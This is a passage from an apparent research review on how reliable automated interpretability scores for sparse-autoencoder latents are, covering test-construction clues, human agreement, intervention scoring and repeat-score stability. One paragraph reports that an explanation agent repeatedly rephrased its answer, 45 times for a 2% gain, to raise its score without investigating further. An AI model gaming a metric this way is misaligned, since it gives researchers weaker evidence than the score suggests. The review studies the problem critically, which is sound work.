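Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them from the pipeline's code and infer which version Neuronpedia had used. A wrong random seed would change only the positions of the marks on non-activating snippets. With those positions drawn at random, the centre rule scored 0.880, still above 0.838. But it beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is no clear advantage.

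The number of marks is a more reliable clue because it doesn't depend on the seed. Non-activating snippets had 3.6 marks on average, and activating snippets had 1.9. A rule that answered "no" whenever a snippet had the number of marks used for non-activating snippets scored 0.969. The clues differ between pipelines, as the table shows.

| Fuzzing items | Explanation-free rule | Rule's balanced accuracy | Language models' balanced accuracy |
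|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia | Centre token marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia | Centre token marked | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Built with delphi | 25th token not marked | 0.978 | not measured |

The Gemma results cover only 12 latents. Their snippets were longer and not centred on the peak, which removed the position clue but not the count clue. Delphi, EleutherAI's code for explaining and scoring latents, no longer centres its snippets by default, but it always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a non-activating snippet. Chen also found that Delphi drew the explainer's examples and the test examples with the same random seed, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for every latent Chen checked. Chen did not measure how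 much this raises scores.

Simulation tests have a similar weakness. OpenAI's 2023 files list each neuron's five most strongly activating excerpts before the others. In a sample of 400 neurons, a rule that predicted activity on every token of those five excerpts and none elsewhere had a mean correlation of 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen devised this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 couldn't have used it because it did not see the order of the excerpts. But the comparison shows that a score of 0.160 is possible without knowing which tokens activate a neuron.

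### Do scorers use the clues?

A clue in the data inflates a score only if the scorer uses it, and Chen did not show that any of the stored language-model scorers did. The best direct evidence comes from items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer. Each of three scorers had only 16 such items in the first 50 latents on Neuronpedia. Eleven were activating snippets with an unmarked centre, and each scorer correctly accepted nine or ten of them. The other five were non-activating snippets with a marked centre, and the scorers correctly rejected them all. This suggests that the scorers were not following the centre rule, though the sample is tiny.

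The number of marks is harder to rule out as a cue. Scorers tended to do better on latents where the counting rule also did better (rank correlation of about 0.3). They may have noticed the number of marks, or latents that fire sharply on one or two tokens may be easier to explain.

Other experiments suggest that scorers do rely on the explanation. When Paulo and colleagues assigned explanations at random, fuzzing scores fell almost to chance. A scorer that relied on the marks would have kept most of its accuracy. Heap and colleagues' noise control also suggests this, if their version of EleutherAI's code marked snippets as the current one does. The clue would then have been present in the control too, yet the control's scores stayed near chance.

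Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's snippets to predict which tokens activate a latent. With explanations, the model reached a correlation of 0.526 on new latents. The same kind of model trained without any explanations reached 0.438, so the explanations added only about a sixth of the score.

Chen also tested whether the clues change how latents rank. For this test, the scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text, and the task was simulation. Chen ranked 49 latents by Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's snippets, and again by its scores on new text without the centred peaks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. The scores on Neuronpedia's snippets correlated less strongly with the centre rule's scores, at 0.51. By the criterion Chen had set in advance, these results don't show that the clue distorts the ranking. They don't rule out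 a modest distortion either, because in trials on artificial rankings the criterion detected a distortion only when the clue had a weight of about 0.6 or more.

For the new text, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web pages. Each latent had five windows containing an activation at a random position and five chosen at random. Predicting activity at the centre now scored 0.003, and the best single position for all latents, chosen in hindsight, scored 0.015. Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled between latents. Most of its score came from picking out the right tokens within a window rather than from telling active windows from inactive ones.

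Jev had averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's snippets for the same 49 latents, and it scored lower on the new windows for 44 of them. The centred peaks may account for some of the drop, but the new windows were also longer and had a different mix of active and inactive text.

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, also scored much higher on the new windows with the right explanations (0.194) than with shuffled ones (0.019). But it did not clearly beat a rule that knew the best position to guess for each latent, which scored 0.171. Jev clearly beat that rule, scoring higher on 38 of the 49 latents.

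## How far can the scores be trusted, and what checks have been proposed?

Researchers have compared the scores with human judgments to test whether people would find a latent understandable. Null baselines can't test this, though they can show that a score is weak evidence.

### Agreement with people

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of 81 latents against about 700 snippets, with at least five per latent. Raters chose from four options, ranging from "not related to the text" to a full account of the activating tokens. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with the average ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Surprisal and embedding scores correlated more weakly, at 0.34 and 0.32.

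These correlations measure how well the scores and the human ratings agree on the order of explanations, so they can't show whether the scores are too high overall. If every fuzzing score were 0.2 too high, the correlation would still be 0.69. The raters also judged explanations rather than the latents themselves, so a clear latent with a bad explanation would get both a low rating and a low score.

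Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoided the second problem with a task called intruder detection. The evaluator sees five 32-token snippets. Four activate the latent, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The activating tokens are marked in the four, and a similar number of random tokens are marked in the intruder. The evaluator has to pick the intruder, and random guessing is right 20% of the time. The four activating snippets come from the same activation decile, and the latent's score is the evaluator's accuracy averaged over deciles.

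The researchers did the task themselves on 105 latents from SmolLM2 135M, a very small open model. They found the intruder 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the highest deciles. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Two raters agreed closely on 40 of the latents (a correlation of 0.87), but both were specialists, and other readers might do worse.

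Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with human accuracy. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.52, so the choice of evaluator matters. Fuzzing scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.77 and detection scores at 0.48. In both studies, fuzzing was closer to human judgment than detection was. The format may have helped fuzzing in this one, because fuzzing and the intruder task both mark tokens and detection doesn't.

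Intruder detection also gives evidence about a latent's whole activation range. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest decile than for the weakest, but it stayed well above chance even for the weakest. The most interpretable latents stayed above 75% throughout. In a variant of the task, all five snippets activated the latent, but one came from a different decile. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a very weak activation among very strong ones 51% of the time. If most latents stood for a single yes-or-no concept, strong and weak activations would look alike and accuracy would be near the 20% expected by chance. When the task was to find one strong activation among weak ones, Llama did worse than chance. The meaning of many latents therefore changes with activation strength, but not along a smooth scale from weak to strong.

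### Latents that score too low

People mostly did better than Claude at finding intruders, so the automated score understated how interpretable these latents were. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests that Claude was not relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see.

Scores can also be too low because they only measure how well a description predicts when a latent fires. Some latents are easier to describe by what they make the model write. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but no simple description covers the text that activates it, and its detection score was 0.6.

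They designed intervention scoring for such latents. They intervene on the latent while the model writes, and a second model then estimates how probable the explanation is, given the resulting text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{text with intervention})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\right]$$

Here z is the explanation, and S is positive if the intervention makes the explanation more probable. A strong enough intervention could make any model repeat one word, which would be trivial to explain, so the team compares interventions of equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's next-token probabilities. Latents from a trained SAE scored higher than latents from a randomly initialised one, so the method passes at least that null baseline.

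Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Intervention scoring used explanations written from the latent's effects, while fuzzing used explanations written from the text that activates it. So a low fuzzing score is poor evidence that a latent is uninterpretable.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues audited explanations of neurons and found that a high simulation score is also poor evidence that an explanation captures a neuron's effects on the output. The failure rate may differ for SAE latents, but fuzzing and detection don't measure effects on the output either.

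### Is the explanation or the latent at fault?

A low score can come from a bad explanation, a messy latent or a weak scorer. In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne tried to separate these causes. They first read the explanations that EleutherAI's Delphi produced for 50 latents in a Gemma 2 2B SAE, and judged 19 (38%) inadequate. Of the 19, seven had the wrong breadth, seven described the input when the latent was about the output, two were factually wrong and three were hard to read.

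They then built an agent that could test hypotheses on new text and intervene on the model. They compared its explanations of 27 latents with those from Delphi and from human experts, who could also run such tests.

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

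The post's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% and 84% for the automated methods, but the experts' figure is their detection score, while the other two are averages. The experts' average was 14 to 16 points below those of the automated methods.

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scorer penalises careful explanations. For one latent, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. Most of that drop must come from scorer errors, because any snippet that fits Delphi's explanation also fits the expert's, and the two extra phrases are too rare in random text to cause many false alarms.

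Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that many latents have no clean meaning. Each latent's best score across the three methods averaged 91.6% for latents with at least half their activation on one token, but only 76.7% for latents whose most common token accounted for less than a tenth. They call this weak evidence, and a scorer that handles complicated explanations poorly would produce the same pattern.

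Their agent also learned to optimise for the score. On one latent, it rephrased its explanation 45 times for a 2% gain without investigating further. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both the agent and Delphi. A score optimised in this way is weaker evidence than the same score on a first attempt.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the problem to the latents. Three experts used the paper's visual tool to sort all 16,384 latents of a Gemma 2 9B SAE. Each expert judged between 45% and 51% of the latents to be well explained. Most of the others were "noisy", meaning their activating snippets had no coherent pattern.

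However, each expert gave a final label to only about 100 latents by hand, and a classifier labeled the rest, often wrongly. The hand labels are more reliable, and they support the same conclusion. The experts called a latent noisy 61 times, and in 20 cases they found that the explanation had missed a pattern. Some of the noisy latents may still have a clear effect on the output, which the tool does not show.

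Kim and colleagues also tried sorting the latents by scores alone. Of the latents labelled noisy in their reference set, this rule classified 58% as well explained. The scores overstated interpretability here, but the rate is probably not typical because the reference set overrepresented ambiguous latents. The team had also chosen the rule's default cut-off partly to split the latents into roughly equal groups.

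### Do repeated scores agree?

A score can't be a good guide to a latent if it changes whenever someone repeats the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much scores change, using about 250 latents in most tests from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied four parts of the pipeline, one at a time:

- the text corpus (two collections of general text, Wikipedia, or computer code)
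- the random draw of ten activating examples from the 100 strongest
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the explanation (the original or one of three paraphrases)

They scored simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity is high when the snippets that most strongly activate a latent all express the concept in its explanation.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

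$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

An invented example has three latents, each scored on two draws. In both groups, every latent's score moves by 0.1 between draws.

| Latent | Varied group, draw 1 | Varied group, draw 2 | Similar group, draw 1 | Similar group, draw 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
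| C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The variance within each latent is 0.005 in both groups. In the varied group, the latents' averages are 0.85, 0.65 and 0.45, with a variance of 0.04. Each average covers two draws, so noise contributes half of 0.005, or 0.0025, to that variance, leaving 0.0375 between latents. The ICC is 0.0375/(0.0375 + 0.005), or about 0.88. In the similar group, the averages are 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, with a variance of 0.0025. Noise alone would produce that much, so the ICC is 0. A low ICC can therefore mean that the scores are noisy or that the latents differ little. An estimate can fall below zero if the averages vary less than expected from noise alone.

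The table lists the results for Pythia-160M first, then Apertus-8B. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or more as good.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
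| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection was the steadiest score overall. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, even when only the wording changed. No score was reliable across draws or corpora, although fuzzing did better than the others across draws. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

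Some of the disagreement between corpora may be legitimate, since a latent for legal language should behave differently on computer code. But rankings also did not match between the Pile and C4, the two general corpora.

Together, these pipeline choices accounted for more of the variance in every score than SAE type did, on both models. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw alone accounted for 59% and SAE type for less than 7%. The comparison is between four sources of variation combined and a single one, and it covers only three SAE types. Even so, a small difference between two papers' scores could easily come from their pipelines.

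Small tests probably explain part of the instability. The detection test had ten activating and ten random snippets per latent. If a scorer is right 75% of the time, its measured accuracy on 20 snippets has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{20}} \approx 0.10$$

With the 200 snippets that Paulo and colleagues used, it would be about 0.03.

The conclusion about fuzzing may also be too general. If errors are independent, the square of a score's correlation with any other measure can't exceed the score's reliability. Fuzzing's correlation of 0.77 with human intruder accuracy in Paulo and Belrose's tests, which used 100 prompts per latent, therefore implies a reliability of at least 0.59. That is well above any of the values here. Van der Ben and colleagues also put the wrong marks inside activating snippets, the version of fuzzing in which EleutherAI's first scorer missed most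 errors.

All of this concerns reliability, not validity. A score that gave the same wrong answer every time would have a perfect ICC.

Averages over many latents are much steadier than scores for single latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, a standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. SAEBench's automated interpretability score averages a detection-style test over 1,000 latents. Five runs on the same Gemma 2 2B SAE with different random seeds gave a mean score of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004.

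But the average score distinguishes poorly between SAEs. Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs and scored them repeatedly during training. The spread in scores between the SAEs was only 1.8 times the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next, compared with 14.2 times for reconstruction error. With four similar SAEs, variation between training runs and checkpoints obscured any difference between the designs.

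Chanin also ran two null baselines, with 200 latents each. An SAE with random weights, adjusted so that as many latents fired as in the trained SAE, scored 0.694, compared with 0.790 for the trained one. The score is not a balanced accuracy, so its floor need not be 0.5. Shuffling the trained SAE's decoder directions left the score at 0.790, because it depends only on when latents fire. It would stay the same even if every latent had the wrong effect on the model. Chanin still recommends reporting the score by default, since it is repeatable and rises as an SAE trains.

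### Proposed checks

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check for researchers to run before interpreting scores. Researchers repeat the scoring with several random draws. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lists of top latents overlap at least twice as much as chance would predict. Overlap is the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

The second threshold is lenient. For the top ten of 250 latents, the chance level is 10/490, or about 0.02. Two lists that share only one latent overlap by 1/19, or about 0.05, which is 2.6 times chance.

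One proposed reporting checklist covers the corpus, how researchers chose the activating examples, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. It leaves out the scorer and the choice of non-activating snippets, both of which can change scores.

The purity score comes from FADE, a framework that Puri, Jain and colleagues published in 2025. According to Kim and colleagues, FADE uses four measures to separate faults in an explanation from faults in the latent.

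| Check | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring across deciles | Explanations that fit only the strongest activations | Explanations that also fit much non-activating text |
| Close negatives | Explanations that leave out the context | Whether the explanation or the latent is at fault |
| Latent sensitivity | Latents that stay silent on text like their activating examples | Latents that also fire on unrelated text |
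| Explanation-free rules | Clues in how researchers built the test items | Whether the scorer used those clues |
| Shuffled explanations | Scores that don't depend on the explanation | Explanations that are vague but better than a random one |
| Random baselines | High averages that need no learning | Faults in single latents |
| Intruder detection | Clear latents with bad explanations | Latents that only track a common word |
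| Intervention tests | Explanations that get the effect on the output wrong | Wrong predictions of when the latent fires |
| FADE | Bad explanations mistaken for bad latents | Instability, since purity changes from draw to draw |
| Stability check | Scores that depend on the draw of examples | Errors that recur on every draw |
| Reporting checklist | Hidden differences between papers' pipelines | Faults that all the pipelines share |
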